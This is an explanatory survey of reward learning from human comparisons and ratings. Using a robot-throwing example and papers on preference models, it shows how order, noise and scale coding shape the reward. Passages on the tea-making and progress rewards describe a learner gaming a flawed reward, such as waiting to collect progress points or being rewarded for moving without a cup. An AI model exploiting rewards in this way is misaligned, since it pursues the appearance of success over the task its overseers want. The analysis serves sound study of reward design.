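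Splitting the pairs also discards which throw each winner beat. A throw that landed 12 metres from the goal and beat one at 15 metres joins the same set of winners as throws that hit the goal. If people compare throws at random, good throws still win more often and make up most of the set. But if they mostly compare bad throws with worse ones, SARA will learn to imitate bad throws.

#### Using answers only to explore

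*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne et al., 2023) limits the harm from wrong answers by keeping human answers out of the policy's training objective. People say which of two states is closer to the goal. The robot uses a model trained on their answers to choose a promising state it has already reached, then returns there and explores further. It learns its policy separately, from its own recorded attempts, by treating whatever state it reached as the goal of the actions that led there.

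If wrong answers send the throwing robot to practise around 7 metres instead of 5, it loses time, but what it learns about throwing 7 metres is still true. Errors therefore mostly slow the search instead of changing what the robot tries to achieve. The method needs a goal specified in advance, such as a place or an arrangement of objects, so it doesn't help with a comfortable gait or a helpful answer, where only people's judgements define success.

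## Can order alone tell a learner how much better one outcome is?

A learner can end up with the wrong reward even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose one reward function scores a throw as minus its distance from the goal in metres, and another scores it as minus the square of that distance. A throw that misses by 2 metres gets −2 from the first and −4 from the second. Both functions put every pair of throws in the same order, so error-free comparisons of single throws fit them equally well, however many the learner collects.

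The two functions lead the robot to choose different techniques. A steady technique always misses by 1 metre, while an erratic one hits the goal half the time and misses by 1.8 metres otherwise.

| | Steady technique | Erratic technique | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance reward | −1 | −0.9 | Erratic |
| Average squared reward | −1 | −1.62 | Steady |

A robot that can produce any outcome it chooses only needs to know the order of the outcomes, because it just has to pick the best one. When the outcome is uncertain, the robot also needs to know how much worse a bad outcome is than a good one, because it has to weigh the chance of one against the risk of the other.

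The same problem arises when one decision affects several cases. Suppose the robot uses one setting for a heavy ball and a light ball, and both miss by 1 metre. A new setting would make the heavy ball hit the goal but make the light ball miss by 1.8 metres. Under the distance reward, the gain of 1 outweighs the loss of 0.8. Under the squared reward, the gain is still 1 but the loss is 2.24, so the robot should keep the old setting. Training a language model constantly involves this kind of trade-off, because a single set of parameters produces the answers to every prompt.

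### Size from the frequency of choices

Real judges make mistakes. Under Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes are rarer when the difference in reward is larger, so a learner can use their frequency to estimate the size of that difference. The table shows how often a person following the Bradley-Terry model would choose the closer throw under each reward.

| Comparison | Distance reward | Squared reward |
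|---|---|---|
| A hit against a 1-metre miss | 73% | 73% |
| A 1-metre miss against a 1.8-metre miss | 69% | 90% |
| A hit against a 1.8-metre miss | 86% | 96% |

A learner that knows these frequencies can tell the two rewards apart. With a perfect judge, every entry would be 100% and the difference would disappear.

The designer can convert choice frequencies into sizes of reward differences only by assuming an error distribution, which sets the unit and also affects the ratios between them. If people choose one option 75% of the time in one pair and 99.9% of the time in another, the second difference is 6.3 times as large as the first under a logistic error distribution, but 4.6 times as large under a normal one.

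Even careful annotators can make errors. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive both models by assuming that each annotator answers consistently but overvalues or undervalues particular responses. The learned reward is then measured in units of the typical disagreement between annotators.

A more serious problem is that people's errors may have nothing to do with what they care about. Suppose a person's true reward is the squared one, but their only mistakes come from misjudging how far each throw missed, with the usual error of 0.5 metres. They choose a hit over a 1-metre miss 92% of the time, and a 1-metre miss over a 1.8-metre miss 87% of the time. Thurstone's model converts these frequencies into differences in the ratio of 1 to 0.8, which is exactly the distance reward. The robot therefore adopts the erratic technique,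 although the person would prefer the steady one. The learned reward ranks every pair of outcomes correctly but gets the sizes of the differences wrong, and collecting more answers would not correct them.

Some developers discard the frequencies before training. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that many prominent systems reduce people's opinions on a pair to the majority vote and treat the rest as noise. A 51% majority then produces the same label as a 99% majority.

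### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much a learner could find out about a reward from unlimited data of various kinds. For each kind, they asked which changes to the reward would leave the data the same. No learner can detect such a change from that data, so at best it can narrow the reward down to a set of rewards that differ only by these changes.

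*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A *zero-preserving monotonic transformation* can stretch rewards unevenly but keeps their order and leaves zero at zero. Replacing the distance reward with the squared reward is an example, because a hit scores zero under both.

The third change, *potential shaping*, attaches a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

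to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. A robot might, for instance, earn a bonus for approaching the goal and pay it back for moving away. Along a complete trajectory, the additions cancel except for the value at the starting state. If Φ is the same at every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount and their order doesn't change. Potential shaping is harmless in one important respect, since it never changes which policies are optimal.

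| Unlimited data of this kind | What the learner still can't determine |
|---|---|
| The exact return of every complete trajectory | Potential shaping with Φ equal to 0 at the start |
| Choice frequencies for clips of any length | Nothing |
| Choice frequencies for complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ at every start |
| Error-free order of clips of any length | At least positive scaling, at most any zero-preserving monotonic transformation |
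| Error-free order of complete trajectories | At least positive scaling and potential shaping with equal Φ at every start |
| Error-free preferences between gambles over complete trajectories | Exactly positive scaling and potential shaping with equal Φ at every start |

The table leaves out rewards for events that never occur in the data, which no learner can determine.

The second row is consistent with the earlier finding that comparisons fix neither the origin nor the unit of a reward, because Skalse and colleagues fix both by assumption. They include an empty clip in the comparisons, and its return of zero sets the origin. They also treat the judge's reliability as known, which sets the unit.

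Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than error-free ones. Skalse and colleagues explain that logistic errors, which they call Boltzmann noise, reveal cardinal information, but that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and won't hold for many other kinds. The learner must also know exactly how often each outcome is preferred in every pair, which takes unlimited repetitions.

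A clip's return is a sum, so how much a learner can infer from the error-free order of clips depends on the task. Suppose a person compares a practice session in which two throws each miss by 1 metre with another in which one throw hits and one misses by 1.8 metres. Ignoring discounting, the sessions total −2 and −1.8 under the distance reward, but −2 and −3.24 under the squared reward. One error-free answer therefore distinguishes two rewards that no comparison of single throws could. This works only if the person judges a session by its total and doesn't, for example, mainly remember the worst throw.

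Skalse and colleagues found that, for most of the data sources they studied, the remaining uncertainty about the reward doesn't matter if the only goal is an optimal policy for the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception because order isn't enough in environments that involve chance. A robot that learned from such comparisons in a windless simulator might pick the best throw there but choose badly outdoors, where it has to decide how much risk to accept.

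### An impossibility theorem for language models

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply the argument to language models, replacing chance with the trade-off between prompts. They prove that no training algorithm is guaranteed to select the most preferred available model if its only data are judgements of which response to a prompt is better.

The proof needs two models and two prompts:

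1. Model A gives the better response to the first prompt, and model B gives the better response to the second.
2. One developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers model A overall. Another cares more about the second prompt and prefers model B.
3. Both developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, so their comparisons are identical.
4. An algorithm that receives identical data must select the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

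In one illustration, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and model B is better by 0.2 on each of two other prompts. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far more valuable.

The theorem depends on a trade-off between prompts. A developer who could choose the response to every prompt separately would take the better one each time, and order would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training involves trade-offs. They tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. Some of these examples may have been mislabelled, and a rising loss on those would not indicate harm.

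The theorem is also narrower than the paper's claim that alignment needs cardinal feedback, because it proves impossibility only for comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Asking the developer in the proof which of the two models they prefer overall would show which model is better for them, and the answer would still be an ordinal judgement. Such judgements are hard to collect in practice, since people may need weeks of use to decide between two large models.

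#### Can frequencies fill the gap?

The theorem assumes consistent answers, so the frequencies of noisy choices could in principle show how much better one outcome is. Whitfill and Slocum respond with an example of two improvements that nearly everyone would prefer. One fixes an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Both win almost 100% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model treats them as equally important.

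*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) supports the point with a model of how easily people can tell which option is better. In the model, ease depends on the difference in value divided by a measure of how dissimilar the options' features are. For the same difference in value, people therefore choose more reliably between similar options, and most reliably when one option is at least as good in every respect. It is easy, for example, to choose between two versions of a text that differ only in a corrected spelling error, even though the difference in value is small.

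Another obstacle is that developers often collect only one judgement on each pair, so the reward model has to infer a frequency by treating similar pairs as repetitions of each other. Sun and colleagues prove that this can work, since a Bradley-Terry network converges to the true reward, up to a constant, given enough comparisons and a sufficiently regular reward. But the proof assumes that the errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the spelling example gives reason to doubt.

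### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask for sizes in money. An annotator ranks two responses and states the most they would be willing to pay to get the better one. If w is that amount, the reward model minimises

(reward of the better response − reward of the worse response − w)²

An improvement worth 5 dollars then counts the same as five improvements worth 1 dollar each. The researchers divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation to allow for people who generally name larger or smaller sums. They also prove that, with enough accurate answers, maximising the fitted reward always selects the most preferred model.

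Five annotators supplied more than 25,000 such judgements on pairs of chatbot responses. They reported that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing a response. On a small set that several annotators judged, they agreed about 67% of the time. The researchers also tried asking for values relative to a reference improvement instead of in money, and they kept both kinds of answer.

#### Do the amounts contain information about size?

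Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another, with DPO, on the choices alone. On held-out pairs, the model trained on amounts predicted people's willingness to pay with about 56% lower squared error than the DPO model. They take this as evidence that the amounts contain information about the strength of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't recover.

The comparison shows less than it appears to, because only one of the models was trained on the kind of label used in the test. Training with squared error teaches a model to make predictions closer to the average when the labels are hard to predict, and DPO training does not. Suppose the DPO model's predicted differences vary as much as the amounts do and correlate with them at 0.2. Multiplying its predictions by the best-fitting constant would then reduce its squared error by 40% without adding any information.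 The researchers report no test with rescaled predictions.

They also observe that the amounts are more concentrated around their centre than a logistic distribution, and count this against the Bradley-Terry model. But in that model the logistic distribution describes the errors people make when judging a given pair, and reward differences across pairs can have any distribution.

#### Do they lead to better models?

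The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred as a whole. Training then set the mix of the two models. Training on amounts gave more weight to the model the annotator preferred, or to either model in a tie, in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that the annotator had no preference in 12 of these, and that training on amounts favoured the right model in 32 of the other 36.

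This is good evidence that amounts can guide trade-offs, with two reservations. The people who gave the amounts may have added them up before choosing a model, which would make their answers agree. The researchers also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

In a simulation, an existing reward model provided exact differences in reward in place of human estimates of how much better one outcome was. Training on these differences raised the average reward about 50% more than training on choices did. This shows how useful the differences are when they contain no error, but human annotators can't guarantee that accuracy.

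Finally, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the real judgements.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
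| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two models get about the same number of pairs right, but the one trained on willingness-to-pay amounts does better on important pairs and worse on matters of style, which is the method's aim. Weighting the pairs by willingness to pay favours that model, so weighting them by importance is a more independent check. With importance weights from another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain is 3 points.

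Whitfill and Slocum describe the result in the last row as almost 55% more wins. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so this is roughly 30 wins against 19, a difference that could be due to chance. They report no significance tests for this experiment. The direction of the results held when they varied how closely the model had to stay to its starting point, but the gap weighted by willingness to pay ranged from about 4 to 28 points.

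#### Is money a ruler?

The payments were hypothetical, but the researchers cite evidence that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly. If people overstate every amount by the same factor, the best model stays the same, because multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change which model is best. Exaggerating some amounts more than others could change it. For example, someone might name a large sum for a safety correction because it seems the responsible answer, but give an honest amount for better wording.

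The method also assumes that value is linear in money, so that 100 dollars is worth a hundred times as much as 1 dollar. This is reasonable for small sums but doubtful for the corrections that matter most, where what a person can afford may limit the amount they name. In addition, the person pricing a medical correction is an annotator, not the patient who would follow the advice.

Dividing by each person's standard deviation removes differences due to wealth, but also real differences in how much people care. Like other forms of rater normalisation, it works only if everyone judges a similar mix of pairs.

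### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that a reward model only needs *order consistency*, meaning that it ranks any two responses as the true reward does. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward would then serve equally well. They propose replacing the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier that predicts, from one response alone, whether it will win its comparison. The classifier's log-odds become the reward.

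The argument is sound for the use they have in mind, *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Doubling or squaring positive scores would leave the choice unchanged. Each prompt gets its own choice, so there is no trade-off between prompts, and the responses already exist when the choice is made. The robot is in the same situation when it can pick any throw. This explains how their claim and Whitfill and Slocum's theorem can both be true.

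Their experiments don't test the wider claim. They covered more than 12,000 combinations of models, data and annotation quality, but evaluated every reward model by best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the rewards. A reward model that ranked outputs correctly would have scored well even if the sizes of its reward differences were badly wrong.

Sizes matter again when a developer trains the language model on the reward. The usual method rewards high scores but penalises moving away from the original model. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of this training, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to

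original probability × e^(c × reward)

where c sets how strongly training favours reward. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and c is 1. If their rewards differ by 1, the better response ends up with a probability of 73%, and if they differ by 2, with 88%. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling c, so a developer can correct a wrong unit by adjusting one number. Uneven stretching is different. If the reward exaggerates some differences and shrinks others, no value of c will correct both.

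Sun and colleagues also suggest comparing responses to different prompts, since such pairs tend to differ more in quality and are easier to judge. These comparisons order responses across prompts but don't determine how to trade off quality on one prompt against quality on another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a separate constant to the rewards for each prompt never affects which model is best. The best model depends only on how much better one response to a prompt is than another response to the same prompt. A learner that knows a medical answer is better than a grammar answer therefore knows little about whether improving the medical answer matters more.

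### Ordinal questions that reveal size

Size can still come from ordinal answers if the question concerns something other than two certain outcomes.

#### Gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that consistent preferences between gambles determine a person's utilities up to the choice of origin and unit. Skalse and colleagues extended this to rewards, using gambles over trajectories. In the throwing task, the learner could offer the person a choice between a certain 1-metre miss and a gamble that gives a hit with probability p and a 2-metre miss otherwise, then vary p until the person is indifferent. This happens at p = 0.5 for someone with the distance reward and at p = 0.75 for someone with the squared reward.

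Although each answer is only a choice, the indifference point measures how bad a 1-metre miss is on a scale from a hit to a 2-metre miss. The procedure assumes that people handle probabilities correctly, but experiments on risky choice have repeatedly found that they don't. For example, they give too much weight to small chances. Showing the person two batches of ten throws would avoid stating a probability, but would take more viewing time. Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between gambles as possible future work.

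#### Which pair is easier to tell apart?

*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *distinguishability query*. A person sees two pairs of trajectories, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then states a preference for that pair only.

Suppose a person sees two pairs of throws, says which pair is easier to judge, and then says which throw in that pair is better. One pair contains a hit and a 1-metre miss, and the other contains a 1-metre miss and a 1.8-metre miss. Under the distance reward, the differences within the pairs are 1 and 0.8, so the pair with the hit should be easier. Under the squared reward, they are 1 and 2.24, so the other pair should be easier. The first answer therefore separates the two rewards, which unlimited error-free comparisons of single throws could not do. The two answers together carry at most 2 bits, no more than a preference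 on each pair would, but the person never has to judge the harder pair.

Feng and colleagues report that learning was faster and needed less data, particularly in classical control tasks where the strength of a preference affects the expected reward. The question has the same weakness as choice frequencies, because a difference that is very easy to see, such as a corrected spelling error, may not be important. Asking which of two improvements matters more would come closer to what a learner needs, although people may find that harder to answer.

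#### Response times and agreement

A learner may also be able to infer the strength of a preference from how quickly people answer, since they often decide faster when their preference is strong. But some people are faster than others, and long texts take longer to read, so equal response times may not mean equally strong preferences.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, deal with this by using only the order of response times within a group of similar answers:

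1. Put comparisons that share a source of variation, such as the annotator, in one group.
2. Sort each group from the fastest answer to the slowest, and treat this as an order from the strongest preference to the weakest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with strength zero at the end.
4. Train the reward model to make this ranking probable, using the predicted reward difference of each pair as its strength.

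The probability of a ranking comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which treats it as a series of choices. The strongest preference "wins" against everything in the group, the next wins against what remains, and so on, each with a probability proportional to e^(strength). Suppose a person answered pair 1 faster than pair 2. If the model predicts differences of 2 and 1, the ranking has probability

e²/(e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹/(e¹ + 1) = 0.49

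If the model instead predicts a difference of 1 for pair 1 and 2 for pair 2, the probability of the ranking falls to 0.22, so the model learns to give pair 1 the larger difference. The zero at the end of the ranking keeps the preferences in the right direction, because a negative difference would rank below it. Training on a group with only one comparison is equivalent to ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so data without response times can be mixed in.

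In simulations where people's response speeds varied, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley-Terry training to perform equally well. It also recovered the sizes of the true differences better. Shuffling the response times removed much of the benefit, which confirms that the times were informative. But the researchers had generated these times from a model in which strong preferences produce fast answers.

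Results with real response times were disappointing. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model responses, with four judgements on each pair. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a successor to the benchmark used in earlier studies.

| Source of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, relative to Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| Response time | Poor |
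| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points higher, not significant (p = 0.41) |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |

Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that response times failed because annotators also had to grade and justify their choices, and this lengthened the recorded times. They suggest that stated strength failed because the self-reports were noisy and an imbalance between the two labels limited the number of useful rankings.

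Agreement worked best, and it let the model match the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement among annotators is itself a choice frequency. It requires several judgements per pair, so fewer pairs may not mean less work, and it can't distinguish the spelling correction from the medical one. RewardBench 2 measures only whether a model prefers the right response, so the gain shows that information about strength helped the model learn the order of responses, but not whether the sizes of the differences it learned were right.

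In robot-control simulations, the researchers derived preference strength from the known returns. The policies generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

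## How does the design of the scale change what the learner pursues?

Suppose a designer codes "short", "on target" and "long" as −1, 0 and +1 and uses the code as the reward. The robot then learns to throw as far as it can because "long" has the highest number, even if the person never mislabels a throw. If "on target" covers 4.75 to 5.25 metres and the judging error is the usual 0.5 metres, the average reward is 0 for a throw of 5 metres, 0.62 for 5.5 and 0.99 for 6.5.

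An ordered logit or probit doesn't prevent this. If fitted to these labels, it would recover each throw's landing point as the latent value and predict the labels very well. A robot that maximised this value would still throw as far as possible, because the labels aren't ordered from worst to best.

One fix is to give a reward of 1 for "on target" and 0 for the other two labels. The average reward then peaks at 0.38 at the goal and falls to 0.24 at 5.5 metres. But it is practically zero at 8 and 10 metres, so a robot that throws much too far can't tell from the reward that 8 metres is better than 10. To help with this, the robot can use the difference between "short" and "long" to correct its aim or estimate where the goal is, as long as that difference stays out of the reward.

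### Totals, decisions and progress

Asking about quality avoids the signed-code mistake, but people can judge quality in several ways. Most methods assume that people compare the total reward in two clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge *regret* instead, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part in the task,

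regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the best return the learner could still achieve from a given state. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a model based on totals predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −(−2 − 3) − 5 = 0 and the second has a regret of −(−2 − 7) − 5 = 4, so a logistic model based on regret predicts that 98% of people prefer the first.

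Knox and colleagues tested both models on a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. They taught online participants the rewards as amounts of money, then asked which of two short clips they preferred. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the totals model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, and the totals model about 54%, so neither explains most of the variation.

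The effect on the learned policies was also moderate. With about 18 to 90 answers, learning from regret produced near-optimal driving more often than learning from totals. With larger sets, both models always got close to the optimum. One possible reason is that a learner that assumes people judge by totals can fit regret judgements perfectly by adding V(next state) − V(current state) to the true reward of each step. This is potential shaping, which doesn't change the optimal policy.

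Whether people judge the outcome or the decision matters more when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a gust of wind carries a badly aimed throw onto the goal. A person will praise the throw if they judge its outcome, but not if they judge the decision behind it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either and that training or the interface can influence which they choose, so a designer should state which one they want.

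Judgements of decisions can also reveal how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking of outcomes does not show. A person who says that the erratic throwing technique was a better choice than the steady one is weighing the hits against the bad misses. However, this works only if the person can recognise a good decision, an ability that Knox and colleagues expect to be less common among people with little expertise.

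A third option is to ask people how much of the task is complete. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of a robot making tea. One group of 18 rated the robot's performance from 0 to 100 as each video went on, and another group of 18 reported its progress from 0 to 100. The table shows the average answers at the last step.

| What happened | Progress | Rating |
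|---|---|---|
| Everything went well | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| The robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| It stirred without a stirrer | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| It forgot the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| It dropped the cup at the start and never recovered | 23.4 | 91.0 |

In the last row, people gave high ratings because the robot performed the later movements well, even though there was no cup. A learner rewarded with these final ratings would get nearly as much reward for performing the movements without a cup as for making tea. Progress separates success from failure but hardly distinguishes a dropped cup from a carefully placed one, so a learner rewarded for progress alone could learn to handle the cup carelessly. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between the two questions, so it is practical to ask both.

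What the robot pursues also depends on how progress is converted into a reward. If it earns one point per percent of current progress at every step, it can collect 1,800 points by waiting at 90% for 20 steps. Rewarding the increase in progress removes this incentive, because waiting earns nothing.

### Where the cut points lie

Once the question is settled, the designer or the rater has to decide where one label ends and the next begins. Suppose technique A always misses by 0.9 metres, while technique B's landing points are centred on the goal with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. The reward is 1 for "on target" and 0 otherwise.

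| "On target" means | Technique A | Technique B | The robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 metre | 100% | 90% | A |
| Within 0.25 metres | 0% | 32% | B |

Technique B misses by only 0.48 metres on average, but A scores better under the wide definition because all throws within the limit count equally and B's occasional larger misses count as failures. A scores better with any limit of 0.9 metres or more, and B scores better with any smaller limit.

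These percentages assume that the judge measures perfectly. With a judging error of 0.5 metres and the 1-metre limit, a person would call A's throws "on target" 58% of the time and B's 80% of the time. The robot would then choose B, the more accurate technique, instead of A, because A's throws land so close to the limit that many of them seem to fall outside it. The noise helps in this case because it makes the average reward fall gradually with distance instead of all at once.

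#### When everything is "good"

The highest cut point determines when the learner stops improving. If "good" covers every throw within half a metre of the target, a robot whose throws always land 0.4 metres away already earns the maximum reward. This hardly matters early in training, when few throws are that close, but it becomes the main limitation as the robot improves.

Errors among the best attempts also do the most damage when a developer trains a language model. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that are accurate except at one end of the quality range, where they rank responses in reverse order. It measures how far training moves the language model from its starting point by *KL divergence*, which reflects how much the probabilities of responses have changed. When the reward model reversed the order of the best responses, training looked acceptable at small divergences,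 but the win rate collapsed at larger ones. The paper concludes that a reward model can guide training effectively if it ranks high-quality responses accurately.

Giving good and excellent attempts the same top label is a milder fault than reversing their order. Suppose the quality of the starting policy's attempts is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the reward model is correct except that it reverses the order of the top tenth, unlimited training moves the policy towards a quality of 90. If it gives the whole top tenth the same reward, training makes all of those attempts equally likely and the average quality approaches 95. A perfect reward model would lead to 100, and so would one that reversed only the order of the bottom tenth.

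In the cup-and-ball experiment, people who began to reserve five stars for catches made the old and new ratings inconsistent, but they also restored a distinction that the robot needed. Adding a sixth star for catches would have kept that distinction without changing what the earlier ratings meant.

### Which numbers the labels get

With more than two labels, the designer also chooses how much each step up the scale is worth. For example, one policy might always get the middle of three labels, while another gets the bottom label half the time and the top label half the time. If the labels are worth 1, 2 and 3, both policies average 2. Changing the top label's value to 4 raises the second policy's average to 2.5, above the first's, while changing it to 2.5 lowers the second policy's average to 1.75, below the first's.

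The average reward of the first policy minus that of the second is

g₁ × (100% − 50%) + g₂ × (0% − 50%)

where g₁ is the step from the bottom label to the middle one and g₂ is the step from the middle label to the top. The brackets compare how often each policy reaches at least the middle label, and how often it reaches the top. Because one bracket is positive and the other is negative, the winner depends on which step is larger.

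*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) uses the same decomposition to show when recoding cannot reverse a result. Applied to two policies, the condition is that, for every label, one policy earns that label or a better one at least as often as the other does. For example, a policy with 20% bad, 50% fair and 30% good throws beats one with 30% bad, 50% fair and 20% good throws under any coding that keeps the order. A designer can check this condition before relying on a particular coding.

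The two throwing techniques fail the check. Suppose the designer gives 1 point for landing within 1 metre and a bonus for landing within 0.25 metres. Technique A lands within 1 metre more often, while technique B lands within 0.25 metres more often. B has the higher average score only if the bonus is worth more than about 0.3 points.

#### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have argued about the same problem in surveys of happiness. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, examined when answers such as "very happy" and "not too happy" can show which of two groups is happier on average. Without assumptions about how happiness is distributed, the answers can show this only under conditions that are unlikely ever to hold. A companion paper with the same title retested nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness,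 and none could be obtained without such assumptions.

An ordered probit supplies an assumption, namely that the latent value has a normal distribution, but Bond and Lang show that its ranking can be reversed unless the two groups have exactly the same variance. The reversal uses a lognormal transformation, which replaces each latent value v with e^(cv) for some positive c. This keeps the order of individual values but stretches the upper end. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

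e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

Suppose the quality v of two policies is normally distributed, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 for the first, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for the second. The first policy is better on the original scale. Replacing v with e^(cv), with c = 1, changes the averages to 2.7 and 3.1, so the second is better. If the policy with the higher mean also had the larger spread, replacing v with −e^(−cv) could reverse the order. Every rating stays equally probable after either transformation if the thresholds are transformed too, so which version a robot should maximise cannot be determined from any amount of rating data.

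In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke object to a different practice, treating the codes themselves as measurements. They show that this can produce false differences, miss real ones and even reverse the order of two averages, and that the codes offer no sure way to detect these errors. They recommend ordered-probit models instead.

A scale with too little room at the top can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose five labels, coded 1 to 5, have thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. One policy has a latent mean of 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 3. Their average codes are 4.2 and 3.9, so the first policy appears better, although its latent mean is lower. The labels reflect the second policy's failures, but its best results are capped at 5. An ordered probit recovers the latent means only by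 assuming that quality is normally distributed. Because the two spreads differ, Bond and Lang's transformation could reverse the probit's ranking as well.

#### Evidence that people use numbers evenly

Defenders of numerical ratings reply that people may use the scale more evenly than theory requires. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used long-running surveys from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia to compare people's satisfaction ratings with what they did a year later. People who rated their satisfaction with their home, partner or job lower were more likely to leave, and people less satisfied with their health were more likely to go to hospital. A single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables in 9 of 12 comparisons, though often by a small margin.

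Kaiser and Oswald also found that the relationship between ratings and later actions was fairly close to a straight line. This is good evidence that the ratings contain information, but weaker evidence that the steps on the scale are equal. The probability of leaving a job may rise unevenly with dissatisfaction, and uneven use of the scale could cancel that out.

Kaiser and Lepinteur measured scale use more directly. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to place the eleven options along a line so that the distances matched how they had used the scale. They scored the unevenness of each person's spacing from 0, if all steps are equal, to 1, if a single step covers the whole range. The average was between 0.15 and 0.20. About 36% of the people who passed the checks said they had wanted equal steps. Unevenness was similar,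 about 0.14, when people rated their own height and then reported it in units.

On a three-label scale coded 1, 2 and 3, an unevenness of 0.17 would move the middle label to 1.83 or 2.17. That would break the tie between the steady and the erratic policy in either direction, but it wouldn't overturn a large lead.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some order-preserving recoding, but only about 25% could do so under recodings as mild as those people reported. These mild recodings reversed almost none of the main results that were originally significant at the 5% level. The relative sizes of effects were much less stable. For example, the income needed to make up for unemployment varied substantially even under mild recodings.

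For a reward learner, this is only partly reassuring. A clear difference between a good and a bad policy will probably survive any plausible coding. But a robot that must decide how much comfort to give up for speed relies on relative sizes, which are less stable. It also searches many policies for the highest score, so it may pick one that scores well only because of the chosen codes. The evidence on even steps comes from people using a familiar 0-to-10 scale, and people may not space words such as "bad", "fair" and "good" as evenly.

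### Normalising across batches

Ratings and rewards are often converted again before they reach the learner. One such conversion shifts the values in each batch of throws so that they average zero. Like subtracting each rater's average, this creates errors when some batches contain better throws than others.

The method in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by rescaling the predicted returns of all rated clips together to run from 0 to 1. But a single extreme clip then changes the spacing of all the others. Suppose three clips have predicted returns of −2, −1 and 0, which become 0, 0.5 and 1. If a fourth clip has a predicted return of −8, the first three become 0.75, 0.875 and 1. They are now four times closer together, but the constant that describes the rater's reliability hasn't changed, so the model predicts that the rater will find them harder to tell apart until further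 training spreads them out.

This rescaling also removes all information about the reward's zero point and unit. Adding a constant to every clip's return, or multiplying every return by a positive number, leaves the rescaled values and the training loss unchanged. The learned reward's zero point and unit therefore depend on the network's starting values and other training settings.

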